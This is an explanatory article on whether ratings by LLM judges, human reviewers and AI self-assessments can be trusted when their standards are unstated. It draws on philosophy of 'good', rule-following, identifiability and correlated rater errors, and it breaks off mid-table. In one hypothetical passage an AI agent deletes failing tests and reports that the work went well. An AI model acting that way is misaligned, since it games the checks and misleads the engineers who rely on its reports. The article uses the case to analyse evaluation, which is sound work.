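# Whether AI self-assessments and rater judgements can be trusted when the standards behind them are unchecked

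## What an evaluative judgement says, and the standard it depends on

An evaluative judgement states how good or bad something is. It can be a word ("helpful", "unsafe"), a number on a scale, or a choice of one item over another. People who build and test AI systems need huge numbers of these judgements because they have no instrument for measuring many of the qualities they care about, such as whether a reply is helpful or whether a system behaved acceptably. A person or an AI system has to judge the output instead.

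A rater is any person or model that does this judging. Human raters are often contractors, and sometimes subject specialists. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, can do the same work faster and more cheaply. An LLM used this way is called an LLM judge. A model can also make a self-assessment, which is an evaluative statement about its own output, behaviour, abilities or dispositions.

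In preference training, human raters or LLM judges compare pairs of replies, and the developer trains the model to produce replies like the preferred ones. On benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, LLM judges grade answers that are too open-ended for an answer key. The safety reports developers publish with new models can draw on scores from human testers and from LLM judges that read long transcripts, as well as the model's own account of how it behaves.

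Suppose a user asks a chatbot how compound interest works and what £1,000 will become after three years at 5 percent a year. The chatbot writes a long, clear explanation, gives the right total, £1,157.63, and rates its own reply "good, 8 out of 10". A human reviewer gives the same reply a 5. Neither score means much until we know the standard behind it, so the gap alone doesn't show that the chatbot was too generous or the reviewer too harsh.

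### The parts of a standard

A standard is whatever turns the features of a thing into a verdict on it. It has four parts:

- a comparison class, i.e. the things that the rater measures this one against;
- criteria, the features that count;
- weights, how much each criterion counts;
- a cut-off, the point at which the verdict changes, say from "fair" to "good". (A ten-point scale has a whole row of cut-offs.)

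A made-up example shows how much each part affects the score. Say the chatbot's criteria are correctness, clarity and brevity, weighted at 50, 35 and 15 percent. Out of 100, the reply gets 90 for correctness and 90 for clarity, but only 30 for brevity because it is six hundred words long. Its overall merit is therefore 0.5 × 90 + 0.35 × 90 + 0.15 × 30 = 81. The comparison class is other chatbots' replies to the same question, and this reply beats 83 percent of them. The cut-offs are at every tenth of the class, so a reply that beats at least 80 percent but less than 90 percent scores an 8.

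Now change one part at a time, and leave the reply itself alone:

| What changes | Merit of the reply | Share of the class it beats | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81 | 83% | 8 |
| Comparison class: explanations in finance textbooks | 81 | 54% | 5 |
| Criteria: a warning about fees and tax now counts for a third of the total, and the reply has none | 54 | 57% | 5 |
| Weights: brevity now counts for 60 percent | 54 | 52% | 5 |
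| Cut-off: an 8 now takes 95 percent, and 80 to 84 percent earns a 5 | 81 | 83% | 5 |

(The two 54s come from different sums. The new criterion leaves the old ones with two thirds of their former weight, and two thirds of 81 is 54. With brevity at 60 percent, the merit is 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 30. Both changes also alter the merit of every rival reply, which is why the share has to be worked out afresh.)

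The reply's correctness, clarity and length are the same in every row. Few raters, human or AI, calculate such a sum. The four parts describe the pattern in a rater's verdicts, which the rater can follow without being able to write it down.

We therefore need to distinguish two standards. The stated standard is the one the rater was given or claims to use, and the applied standard is the one the rater's verdicts actually follow. A stated standard is usually a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, sometimes with weights and a description of each score level. A rubric can easily leave gaps. For example, it might list correctness, clarity and brevity without indicating how much brevity matters. Whatever the rater uses to fill that gap is part of the applied standard.

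The standard a reviewer applies can also differ from the one she thinks she applies, even when the rubric is explicit. For example, her instructions might give brevity a weight of 15 percent, but after reading two hundred long replies in one afternoon, she might mark down any reply longer than a screen. If asked, she would sincerely say she gives brevity 15 percent, though her verdicts fit a weight closer to 60 percent.

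### Why "good" needs a noun

Dependence on a standard is part of the meaning of "good", and the classic argument for this comes from Geach's 1956 philosophy paper *Good and Evil*. Geach sorts adjectives by a logical test. "This is a red book" splits into two independent claims, that this is a book and that this is red. He calls such adjectives predicative. "This is a big flea" does not split in the same way. If it did, a big flea would be a big animal, since fleas are animals. He calls adjectives like "big" attributive.

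In *Good and Evil*, Geach argues that "good" and "bad" are always attributive. This is fairly easy to accept for "bad", since food supports life but we can't infer that bad food does. For "good", he compares "red car" with "good car". If one person sees that a distant object is red, and a sharp-sighted but colour-blind friend sees that it is a car, they can combine their reports and conclude that it is a red car. But nobody could find out that it is a *good* car by combining a report that it is good with another that it is a car. Geach concludes that "there is no such thing as being just good or bad". A thing can only be a good or bad so-and-so, and where the noun is missing, the context has to supply one.

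Some nouns are too general to supply a standard for calling something good or bad. Geach thinks it is senseless to ask whether Caesar's murder was a bad event. It was a bad thing to happen to a living creature, but a good fate for someone who hoped to be worshipped as a god. Whether it was a good or bad deed by the killers is a separate judgement. The word "event" doesn't specify which of these is meant. The same can be said of "response" and "output", the nouns that tend to go with AI ratings. The reply about compound interest could at once be a good explanation for a beginner, weak financial advice and tiresome to read on a phone.

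Geach answers the objection that "good" would then have a different meaning for each noun, since a good knife and a good stomach have different features. He compares "good" to "the square of". No single multiplier turns every number into its square, since 2 must be doubled and 3 tripled. Yet "the square of" is not ambiguous, and naming the number fixes the answer. On Geach's account, naming the kind of thing likewise fixes which features "good" describes.

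Geach also uses the analogy to explain half-understanding. He says that someone who doesn't know that hygrometers measure humidity doesn't really understand the phrase "good hygrometer", though she knows how she could find out what it means, just as she knows how to find the square of the population of Sark without knowing how many people live there. A reader who sees only "8 out of 10" is in much the same position. She knows what kind of information she would need to interpret the 8, but she doesn't have it.

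Geach's account carries over to ratings only in part. Words like "knife" and "hygrometer" imply a purpose that largely settles the criteria, but "reply" implies very little about purpose. Geach himself admits that it is much harder to get from "man" or "human act" to a good one than from "knife" to "good knife". A chatbot's reply looks like one of the harder cases, since people want such different things from it. So the noun may fix the comparison class but leave the criteria and weights open.

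The other limit is that people seem to call some things bad without meaning bad *of their kind*. A well-written phishing email is a good phishing email, but many people would still say that a chatbot that wrote one had produced something simply bad. A defender of Geach can answer that a noun is implied, because they mean it was a bad thing for an assistant to do. That reply seems right for most practical purposes, because a rater can then ask whether the output is being judged as an email or as conduct. Philosophers still argue about whether it works for every use of "bad".

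Geach's test does not explain the cut-off, but linguistics can help. Adjectives that combine with "very" and "more" are gradable. On a common analysis, they place a thing on a scale, so x is "tall" if x's height exceeds a cut-off that the context sets. The same 1.5-metre boy is tall among eight-year-olds but short among basketball players. Because the context rarely sets the cut-off precisely, some boys are neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall.

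"Good" takes one more step than "tall", because height is a single dimension and a reply has several merits. The criteria and weights must first combine those merits into one overall degree of merit. A reply is then good if its overall merit exceeds the cut-off for the comparison class.

Some gradable adjectives, such as "full" and "straight", depend less on context than "tall" does and leave much less to argue about, because their cut-off is at the end of the scale. "Free of arithmetic errors" resembles "straight", whereas "clear" and "helpful" resemble "tall", so a rater has far more room to apply her own cut-off when judging helpfulness than when checking arithmetic.

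### Describing and recommending

R. M. Hare (1952) argued in *Commending and Choosing*, a chapter of *The Language of Morals*, that "good" does more than describe. On his view, value words combine descriptive meaning with prescriptive meaning, which guides choices, because people use them to commend. To commend a thing is to make known a standard for judging things of its class in general. If the chatbot calls its reply good, it is therefore committed to the same verdict on any other reply that is alike in the relevant respects. Someone who heard enough of its verdicts could learn the standard from them.

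Geach disagreed with the Oxford philosophers who held that "good" is primarily a word of commendation. They recognised that a newspaper report that Hutton "was batting on a good wicket" describes the pitch and recommends nothing. They explained that "good" stands in invisible quotation marks here, meaning that the wicket is of the sort that cricket fans *would call* good. Geach objected that someone who understood cricket but didn't care about it could say what a good batting wicket is without consulting anybody's taste. He added that one can call a man a good burglar without commending him. The description might guide a commando leader who needs burglars for a special job, but Geach thought such occasions too rare to give the word its primary sense.

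Geach accepted some link between "good" and choice. Other things being equal, a person who wants an A will normally choose one she thinks is good, and Geach took this to be part of what it is to want and to choose. But calling something a good A influences only people who happen to be choosing an A.

The quotation-marks reading of "good", which Geach thought little of, fits a rater model trained to predict which replies people prefer. The model's "good" is plausibly shorthand for "what those people would call good", so its score describes their standard. We can use that score without settling whether the model also *recommends* the reply in Hare's sense.

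### Do the two raters disagree?

Suppose the chatbot that gave the reply an 8 counts correctness and clarity and hardly anything else, while the reviewer who gave it a 5 also gives brevity a lot of weight. Both scores may be right, each by its own standard, in which case the chatbot and the reviewer don't disagree. Or they may disagree about how good the reply is.

Philosophers have debated this question using a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. It is based on Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different chemical, XYZ. People there refer to XYZ when they say "water", while people here refer to H₂O. If the two groups argued about whether "water" contains hydrogen, they would just be misunderstanding each other's words.

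Moral realists hold that there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion. Some of them proposed that "good" gets its meaning the way "water" does, by referring to whatever natural property governs people's use of the word over time. Horgan and Timmons (1996) argue against this in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*. They imagine that on Earth, the property governing moral words fits a consequentialist theory, which judges acts by their results. On Moral Twin Earth, it fits a deontological theory, which is built on duties that hold even when breaking them would bring better results. People on both planets otherwise use "good" and "right" in the same way, to deliberate and to settle what to do.

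If "good" worked like "water", the two peoples would mean different things by it and could not contradict each other. Horgan and Timmons find that unbelievable. In a parallel version with Martians, they point out that the two peoples would surely translate each other's moral words and start to debate once they met. They call the mistake chauvinism, because the theory makes one group's standards part of the word's meaning, so that anyone with other standards is not talking about morality at all.

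Horgan and Timmons also give a real example. Putnam described a colleague, whom they identify as Robert Nozick, who thought all government spending on welfare, including public schools, was morally impermissible. Putnam thought this quite wrong. Both men had thought about the question at length, and neither seemed to be missing any relevant facts. Horgan and Timmons think it plausible that the two had different moral standards. If so, the theory that Horgan and Timmons attack implies that the two were talking past each other, but anyone who had watched them argue would have said they disagreed.

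All of this rests on intuitions about what we would say, which Horgan and Timmons treat as strong evidence about meaning, though it can be overturned. Jorn Sonderholm tried to debunk those intuitions in 2013, and Horgan and Timmons replied to him at length in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) argues that the example is described in too little detail and stops being convincing once somebody fills in the rest.

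One response open to people who tie the meaning of "good" to criteria is to accept that the two sides don't disagree. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (Rubin, 2014) discusses this option. It would be a serious problem for ratings, because the 8 and the 5 would be answers to different questions, and averaging them to 6.5 would make about as much sense as averaging a weight and a temperature.

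The other response, from Elliott and Isserow in *Moral Kombat*, denies that disagreement requires shared meaning. They separate disputes, which are exchanges of words, from disagreements, which are conflicts between beliefs, and test the link between the two with stories about Sonya and Kano, who come from different worlds. In one story, Kano seems to say that torturing puppies for fun is fine, but Sonya discovers that "torture" means "play with" in his language, so their dispute was merely verbal. In another, he says that torturing conscious beings is fine, but by "conscious" he means "able to speak". They have misunderstood each other, but they still disagree, because his view permits torturing conscious creatures that can talk and hers forbids it.

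The same can happen with "obligatory". Suppose that Sonya says giving to charity is obligatory, Kano says it isn't, and each statement is true according to the moral theory of the speaker's own world. If the word plays a similar role in both their lives, Sonya will also believe that people usually have strong reasons to give, apart from self-interest, and Kano will believe that they don't, so these beliefs conflict. If the role were not similar, there would be no such conflict. For example, if Kano's people applied "right" only to vigorous exercise, we would conclude that they were talking about fitness.

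This suggests a test for ratings that doesn't depend on the theory of meaning. The test is whether the two raters would give different answers to a question that doesn't use the word "good", such as whether the company should send this reply to the customer, or whether the next version of the model should write more replies like it. If the chatbot and the reviewer would both send the reply, the gap between 8 and 5 may mostly reflect how each uses the scale. If the chatbot would send it and the reviewer would hold it back, they disagree even if they mean different things by "good".

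The rival view ties the meaning of "good" to its role in guiding action. Anyone who sincerely calls something good is more or less recommending it, so two speakers with different criteria still share a meaning and can disagree. *Good on Twin Earth* (2014) presents Moral Twin Earth as a defence of noncognitivism, the family of views on which moral judgements fundamentally express attitudes rather than describe facts. Geach's burglar remains an objection to this view, but another problem matters more for ratings. If the chatbot and the reviewer share only the recommendation, someone who sees only a rating of 8 learns how strongly the rater favours the reply, but nothing about the reply itself. To learn that, the reader still has to find out the rater's criteria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* judges that posterity is unlikely to accept the logical validity of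 Hare's own version.

*Return to Moral Twin Earth* suggests combining a realist account of moral judgements in general with an action-guiding account of the last "ought" before a person acts. On this view, the two peoples use "good" to describe different properties and come into conflict when they decide what to do.

Something like this seems right for ratings, partly because of a point in *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), a response to Timothy Williamson's book *Good as Usual*. Suppose a visitor to Moral Twin Earth knows everything there is to know by both standards. She still has to decide which of them to consult when she acts, and she can't settle that with a theory of what "good" means. A developer who knows both the chatbot's standard and the reviewer's perfectly is in the same position. The 8 is correct by one standard and the 5 by the other, and somebody has to choose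 which standard the product should meet.

### Four ways a rating can mislead

A difference in standards could explain the two numbers, but so could at least three other things. Each has a different remedy, so it is useful to distinguish them.

The reviewer might have given a 7 on another day. Human attention wanders, and language models usually generate text with some randomness, so either can score the same work differently a second time. This random error doesn't consistently raise or lower scores, so averaging many ratings reduces it.

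Averaging many scores does not correct for a difference in standards. If the reviewer compares every reply with textbooks, her scores will stay low however many replies she rates. One common difference is severity, a rater's tendency to give lower scores than other raters for work of the same quality. Statisticians can estimate severity and correct for it. Differences in criteria or weights are harder to correct because they change the ranking of the replies as well as their scores.

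An outside observer may be unable to tell a mistake about the facts from a difference in standards. Hare's account of decisions in *The Language of Morals* helps to separate them by dividing the grounds of a decision into a principle and a statement of the facts. Someone who holds back a remark because it is false acts on a principle against saying false things, but she also has to know that the remark is false. Ratings also depend on both a principle and a statement of the facts.

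Suppose instead that the reply gives the total as £1,150, which is what *simple* interest would yield, and that the chatbot and the reviewer share a standard that puts correctness first. The reviewer checks the sum and gives a 5. The chatbot treats the total as correct and gives an 8. They need to recalculate the total, because discussing criteria would not resolve a disagreement about arithmetic.

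A rater can also be dishonest, judging a reply to be worth a 5 but reporting an 8. A contractor might do this to please a client. The idea is harder to apply to a model, since it isn't obvious that there is any judgement behind the words it prints. We can look at other behaviour that should depend on the judgement, such as which drafts the model chooses. If it always discards drafts that resemble this reply yet still gives them 8s, that is some evidence that the 8 doesn't state what the model judges, but a standard that shifts between choosing and scoring would produce the same pattern.

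A report is honest if it matches what the rater actually judges. This definition is deliberately narrow, so an honest report can be mistaken or rest on a standard that nobody expected. It can also mislead a careful reader even when it contains no mistake. Suppose the chatbot's 8 truthfully means that the reply is better than about four fifths of what other chatbots produce. A teacher takes the 8 to mean "nearly ready to print" and hands the reply to her class. The chatbot didn't lie or get any fact wrong, but the teacher ended up with a false belief because nobody gave her a comparison class and she had to supply her own.

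The same gap can matter much more when models report on their own conduct. Geach remarks that tennis strokes and chess moves are human acts, but that a good chess move is not necessarily a good human act. Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer, is asked to get a program to pass its tests. It deletes the failing tests and reports that the work went well. If the agent's standard was "no test fails any more", the report is honest and accurate. By the standard of the engineer who reads it, deleting the tests is about the worst thing the agent could have done. Asking the agent to be more honest would not close that gap, but asking what it counted as going well might, if the standard it states is the one it applied.

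### Reliability and validity

Researchers who study ratings distinguish two kinds of trustworthiness. Reliability is how consistent scores are when the same rater repeats the rating or another rater does it. Validity is how well scores reflect what they are said to measure.

A rater who scored every reply only by counting its words would be perfectly reliable, since she would give the same scores each time and a second word-counter would agree with her. But her scores would be nearly useless as a measure of correctness. Random error lowers reliability, but the other three faults need not, because a rater can consistently apply an unexpected standard, repeat a factual error or tell the same lie. Agreement between raters doesn't guarantee that their scores are correct either. Two LLM judges that learned from similar data may well share a misconception about compound interest, and they would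 then agree on the same wrong scores.

Scores can therefore be highly reliable and still have low validity. Scores that vary widely at random can't track anything closely, although an average over many of them might.

Reliability also covers both whether a rater gives consistent scores and whether different raters agree, and scores can have one without the other. If the chatbot gives its reply an 8 every time and the reviewer gives it a 5 every time, each is perfectly consistent, but their agreement is poor. Validity always applies to a claim about what the scores measure. The chatbot's 8s could be a valid measure of how a reply compares with other chatbots' replies but a bad measure of whether a teacher should hand it to her class.

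## What scores alone can reveal about the standard behind them

We need to know the standard behind the chatbot's 8s to say what they measure. Often the only evidence about that standard is a list of scores, which is never enough to identify it. A score depends on the thing rated, the standard, and any slips in applying the standard. An observer sees the score and usually the thing rated, but not the standard or the slips, and more than one combination of standard and slips would produce the same list of scores.

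Only the last premise needs much defence. In statistical terms, the premise is that the standard isn't identifiable. A quantity is identifiable if two different values of it can never produce the same distribution of data. *Accounting for Measurement Bias* (2025), a paper on ranking countries by their school test results, takes this definition from a textbook. When a quantity isn't identifiable, collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help.

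### A scale that can slide

On the simplest model of a rating, score = quality − severity. Suppose that the chatbot and the reviewer, who gave the compound interest reply an 8 and a 5, also rate a second reply and give it a 6 and a 3. Here are three explanations of the four scores:

| Explanation | Quality of reply 1 | Quality of reply 2 | Chatbot's severity | Reviewer's severity | Scores for reply 1 | Scores for reply 2 |
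|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is exact, the reviewer harsh | 8 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 8 and 5 | 6 and 3 |
| Add 2 to everything: both are harsh | 10 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 8 and 5 | 6 and 3 |
| The reviewer is exact, the chatbot generous | 5 | 3 | −3 | 0 | 8 and 5 | 6 and 3 |

On this model, the scores show that the reviewer is 3 points more severe than the chatbot and that reply 1 is 2 points better than reply 2. They can't show which rater is too severe or too lenient, because adding 2 points to every reply's quality and every rater's severity leaves the scores unchanged: (quality + 2) − (severity + 2) = quality − severity. Adding more replies and raters would not resolve this ambiguity.

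Statisticians usually fix the zero point of the severity scale by convention. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), which presents a model for estimating severity, makes certain parameters sum to zero and fixes the centre of its prior assumptions about others. For our two raters, we could set the average severity to zero. The chatbot then has a severity of −1.5 and the reviewer 1.5, and the replies are worth 6.5 and 4.5. But this convention would hide the error if both raters were too generous.

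Sometimes scores alone cannot determine the ranking either. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) considers two groups of people who take the same test. Raising one group's average ability by a constant, and adjusting the bias of every question to compensate, leaves the model's predictions unchanged. *Accounting for Measurement Bias* finds the same problem with many countries. Even after the usual conventions, each country's average can shift separately unless the analyst makes a further assumption. Similarly, if every reviewer dislikes how one company's chatbot formats its replies, the scores look the same as they would if those replies were worse.

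### Rules that part on the next reply

Severity aside, any finite list of a rater's verdicts on which replies are helpful fits several rules. Those rules disagree about some reply the rater hasn't seen yet.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the general point with an invented word, "grue". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, a thing is grue if it is examined before some future time *t* and is green, or if it is not examined before *t* and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green and therefore also grue. The evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, yet the two hypotheses make incompatible predictions about any emerald first examined after *t*.

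Goodman argued that we can't rule out "grue" just because its definition mentions a time, since whether a definition does so depends on the language we start from. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before *t* and otherwise green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before *t* and otherwise bleen, so in her language the definition of "green" would mention a time. Goodman proposed that we favour "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many more past predictions, but this explains how we choose without proving the choice right.

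With ratings, we don't need to invent a strange word. Suppose a rater has marked five hundred replies, and two rules fit all her verdicts:

- A reply is helpful if it does what the user asked.
- A reply is helpful if it serves what the user is trying to achieve.

In every case so far, doing what the user asked also served her aim, and the unhelpful replies did neither. The next user owes money on a credit card that charges 20 percent interest. She asks how much to put into a savings account at 5 percent each month so that she can clear the debt in three years. The chatbot calculates the amount correctly but doesn't mention that paying the card directly would be cheaper. This reply is helpful if "helpful" means doing what the user asked, but not if it means serving her aim. Entrenchment doesn't help us predict the verdict, since people often use the word in both ways.

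Saul Kripke's book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) contains a more radical version of Goodman's problem, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022). A woman who has only ever added numbers below 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she always meant *quus*, which matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If so, she should have answered 5. All her past sums fit both functions. Goodman asked which prediction the evidence supports, whereas Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about the woman makes it true that she meant plus, even if she knows everything about her own mind and behaviour.

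Someone asked which rule she is following might point to the general rule she learned at school. A sceptic can reply that the words of that rule can themselves be read in nonstandard ways. The same is true of a rubric. If it says "mark a reply as helpful if it meets the user's need", a rater can take the need to be what the user asked for or what the user is trying to achieve.

She might instead point to her dispositions, meaning what she would answer if someone asked. But she has no disposition to give the sum of numbers too large for her to add. Kripke also objects that what she *would* answer doesn't settle what she *should* answer, given what she means. He rejected an appeal to a machine as well, and the same objection applies to the idea that an LLM judge's standard is somewhere in its parameters, the numbers it acquired in training. The parameters largely determine the judge's verdict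 on any reply, but they don't determine whether that verdict is a correct use of its standard or a malfunction.

A rater who agrees with us on every reply we have tested may not agree with us on the next one. That is a problem for people who use ratings, even though they needn't conclude that nobody means anything by their words, a conclusion Kripke himself called "insane and intolerable".

### A lapse or another standard

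Raters slip, so presumably a few of their verdicts don't follow even the applied standard. To work out the standard, we need to know which verdicts are slips, but we can't identify those without already knowing the standard.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how hard it is to escape this circularity. They study inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI system tries to infer what a person wants from what she does. They model the person with a hidden reward function *R*, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a hidden planner *p*, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of her biases, mistakes and competence. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, or policy, π = *p*(*R*).

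Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any policy. They prove it in one line by choosing a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the observed policy.

A preference for simple explanations would not rule out such an implausible planner. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. By that measure, some absurd explanations are among the simplest. One is that the person wants nothing and behaves this way regardless. Another is that at every moment she wants exactly what she is doing. A third is that she hates exactly what she is doing and always picks the worst option. The program for each needs little more than a description of her behaviour and one short instruction.

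Every sensible explanation also has a reversed version, in which the person wants the opposite of what they want in the original and the planner aims for the opposite of what it is given. The two reversals cancel out and leave the behaviour the same, and the program is hardly any longer. So simplicity can't even distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

Program length depends on the programming language, so the results hold only for languages in which a few basic operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones, but they support this only informally. For example, a sensible explanation would have to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. The result about the twin doesn't depend on this conjecture.

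The same argument applies to ratings, with a standard in place of the reward function and verdicts in place of behaviour. Take the reviewer whose rubric gives brevity a weight of 15 percent, but whose verdicts after two hundred replies fit a weight closer to 60. Perhaps she still holds the rubric's standard but misapplies it because she is tired. Or perhaps she has come to think that long replies are bad and is applying that standard without error. Both explanations fit every score she gave, so the scores can't show whether she needs shorter shifts or a conversation about the rubric. The same question arises when an LLM judge is told to ignore length but still prefers longer replies.

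Watching the reviewer for longer may not help. The ambiguity remains even though Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

### Raters who agree and are wrong

If one rater's scores can't show whether she is right, comparing several raters' scores might. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) proposed a model for patient records that estimates how often each observer makes errors, even when nobody knows the true answers.

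Walter and Irwig (1988) review such methods in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* and explain the procedure. The analyst first guesses the true answer for each item, for instance by taking the majority's answer. The analyst then estimates each rater's error rates from these guesses, uses the error rates to improve the guesses, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. For yes-or-no verdicts, *R* raters involve 2*R* + 1 unknowns: two error rates for each rater (missed cases and false alarms) and the share of true cases. The data provide 2^*R* − 1 independent numbers. With two raters there are five unknowns but only three numbers, so the method needs at least three raters, which gives seven of each.

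This works only if the raters' errors are independent given the true answer, meaning that once we know the truth about an item, one rater's error doesn't make another's more or less likely. If three raters are each wrong on a tenth of items and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong on only one item in a thousand, so their agreement is strong evidence. But if they all learned the same misconception, they could all be wrong on the same tenth of items, and their agreement would look perfect.

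When raters' errors aren't independent, the Dawid–Skene model makes those who share errors look more accurate than they are. Walter and Irwig point out that clinicians with similar training are likely to misclassify the same patients, and that a colleague who doesn't share their errors may then wrongly seem less skilled. In their example, three readers examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. The model estimated that the first reader missed 36 percent of the men with pleural thickening, and that the other two missed 24 and 25 percent. The first reader may have been less accurate, but Walter and Irwig note that he may also have used different diagnostic strategies, and that the results are consistent with shared errors between the other two.

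Checking the model's fit is not a reliable safeguard. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated 504,000 data sets with four diagnostic tests, two of which shared errors. The model overestimated the share of sick people that those two tests detect, by a median of 9 percentage points. The most sensitive check detected a problem in 74 percent of cases, but it identified the right pair of tests only 12 percent of the time and a wrong pair 65 percent of the time.

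Okkaoglu and colleagues also had to require that every test perform at least as well as chance. This rules out a mirror-image solution in which the sick are labelled healthy and the healthy are labelled sick, much like the twin explanation with reversed values.

It is a poor assumption that LLM judges are independent. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) attributes their shared failures to overlapping training data, similar architectures and reused prompt templates. *CARE* (2026) adds that features such as verbosity or formality can sway all the judges at once.

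In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the effect with nine judges from seven model families. The judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and Kohli counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such item. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.99 percent if their errors had been independent. By a standard formula, *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r* are equivalent to *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent votes. With *r* = 0.391, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 votes. The Dawid–Skene model and other established methods of combining votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent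 judges would achieve.

"Wrong" here means different from the human majority. About half of the confusions on the 51 items came from judges who saw a contradiction where most people didn't. The judges might share a mistake, or they might share a standard with a lower cut-off for what counts as a contradiction, and we can't tell which from the votes.

More accurate judges don't necessarily have more independent errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were each right on 91 to 93 percent of one set of comparisons. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

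None of this justifies relying on a single judge. In diagnostic testing, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* finds that wrongly assuming tests are independent is still much better than treating one imperfect test as infallible.

### What has to come from outside the scores

People work out one another's standards every day, so there must be practical ways to do it. All of these ways use information that the scores don't contain.

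We could assume something about how raters go wrong. Researchers using inverse reinforcement learning often assume noisy rationality, which means that people choose an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so they choose better options more often. Applied to ratings, this would make slips random, and the usual verdict on replies of a given kind would reveal the standard. That answers the puzzle about lapses, but the answer is wrong if the slips are systematic, since a reviewer who is tired every afternoon would seem to care about brevity. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that when people agree about who is being irrational, they must share "normative assumptions" that they didn't learn from observation. Assuming rationality also doesn't stop the scale from sliding, because a perfectly rational rater can still be harsh or lenient. Nor does it help us tell apart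 two rules that fit every tested reply, or detect a bias that all the raters share.

Anchors, which are items of known quality, stop the scale from shifting. If we know that reply 1 deserves a 7, the chatbot's severity is −1, the reviewer's is 2, and reply 2 is worth 5. Anchors also expose shared errors by letting us count how often the raters are wrong together. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of trusted examples for this purpose. *Latent Class Analysis*, a study of tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, found in simulations that without any definitively diagnosed cases, the model could fail to recover the true values even with larger samples, particularly when the disease was rare.

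Any set of anchors is finite, so two rules can give the same scores on all of them and different scores on the next reply. A wrong score on an anchor also doesn't reveal whether the rater made a mistake or used another standard. An anchor needs a standard of its own, too. Anyone can check that £1,157.63 is the right total, but somebody had to judge that a reply deserves a 7 for helpfulness, and the anchor then measures other raters against that person's standard.

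Experiments are the best way to separate rival rules. Long replies are often thorough, so ordinary scores may not show whether a rater rewards length or thoroughness. A tester can find out by adding empty padding to a reply and asking for a new score. A tester could also write cases like the credit card question, where the user's request differs from her aim. Each such case eliminates some rules, although infinitely many grue-like ones always remain.

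Changing the replies can't show whether a rater has lapsed or holds a different standard, because Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows everything such experiments could show and still can't tell. Changing the rater's circumstances is more promising. If the reviewer stops penalising long replies after a break, tiredness is the natural explanation, provided we assume that her rested verdicts reflect her standard better than her tired ones. Experiments also can't show how severe a rater is, since severity cancels out when we compare two of her scores. And if a whole panel gives padded replies higher scores, the panel shares a taste for padding, but we need a standard of our own to call that an error.

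Knowing how a rater was trained gives us reason to expect one rule over another. If a judge model learned from people who rewarded replies for doing exactly what the user asked, it will probably call the credit card reply helpful. Training history can also help us tell lapses from rules. If the reviewer's trainer kept telling her to punish long replies, her low scores for them are more likely to come from following that instruction than from fatigue. These conclusions are only probable, because training also consists of finitely many examples and instructions. If the request and the aim coincided in all of them, the training fits both rules equally well, as the test did. Training history doesn't reveal the level of the scale unless it included items of known quality, which would be anchors.

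The errors of AI judges from different companies can be about as correlated as those of judges from the same company. Hossain and colleagues predicted that judges from the same model family, or with the same style of prompt, would share more errors than other judges. One data set showed such an effect for model families, but their main one supported neither prediction. There, leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, against 0.40 for three Gemini models from Google. When they paired a leading model with a small, considerably less accurate open-weight one, the correlation was only 0.07. Using judges from three different companies therefore doesn't ensure three independent opinions. Measuring how far their errors overlap requires examples with trusted answers.

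## Repeat ratings and agreement between raters

Trusted answers are expensive, and for a quality like helpfulness it isn't obvious who could supply them. Consistency checks need only more ratings. Four are common:

- Repeat the rating. The same rater scores the same reply again, ideally after forgetting the first score. (Psychologists call this test–retest.)
- Swap the order. A rater who compared reply A with reply B sees the pair again with B first.
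- Reword the instructions without changing their meaning.
- Ask several raters about each item and count how often they agree.

The repeat check and the swap check catch different faults. A judge that always picks the first reply would, on every pair, pass the repeat check but fail the swap check.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two reviewers label the same 100 chatbot replies as safe or unsafe. Each calls 90 of them safe, and they agree on 84:

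| | Second reviewer: safe | Second reviewer: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
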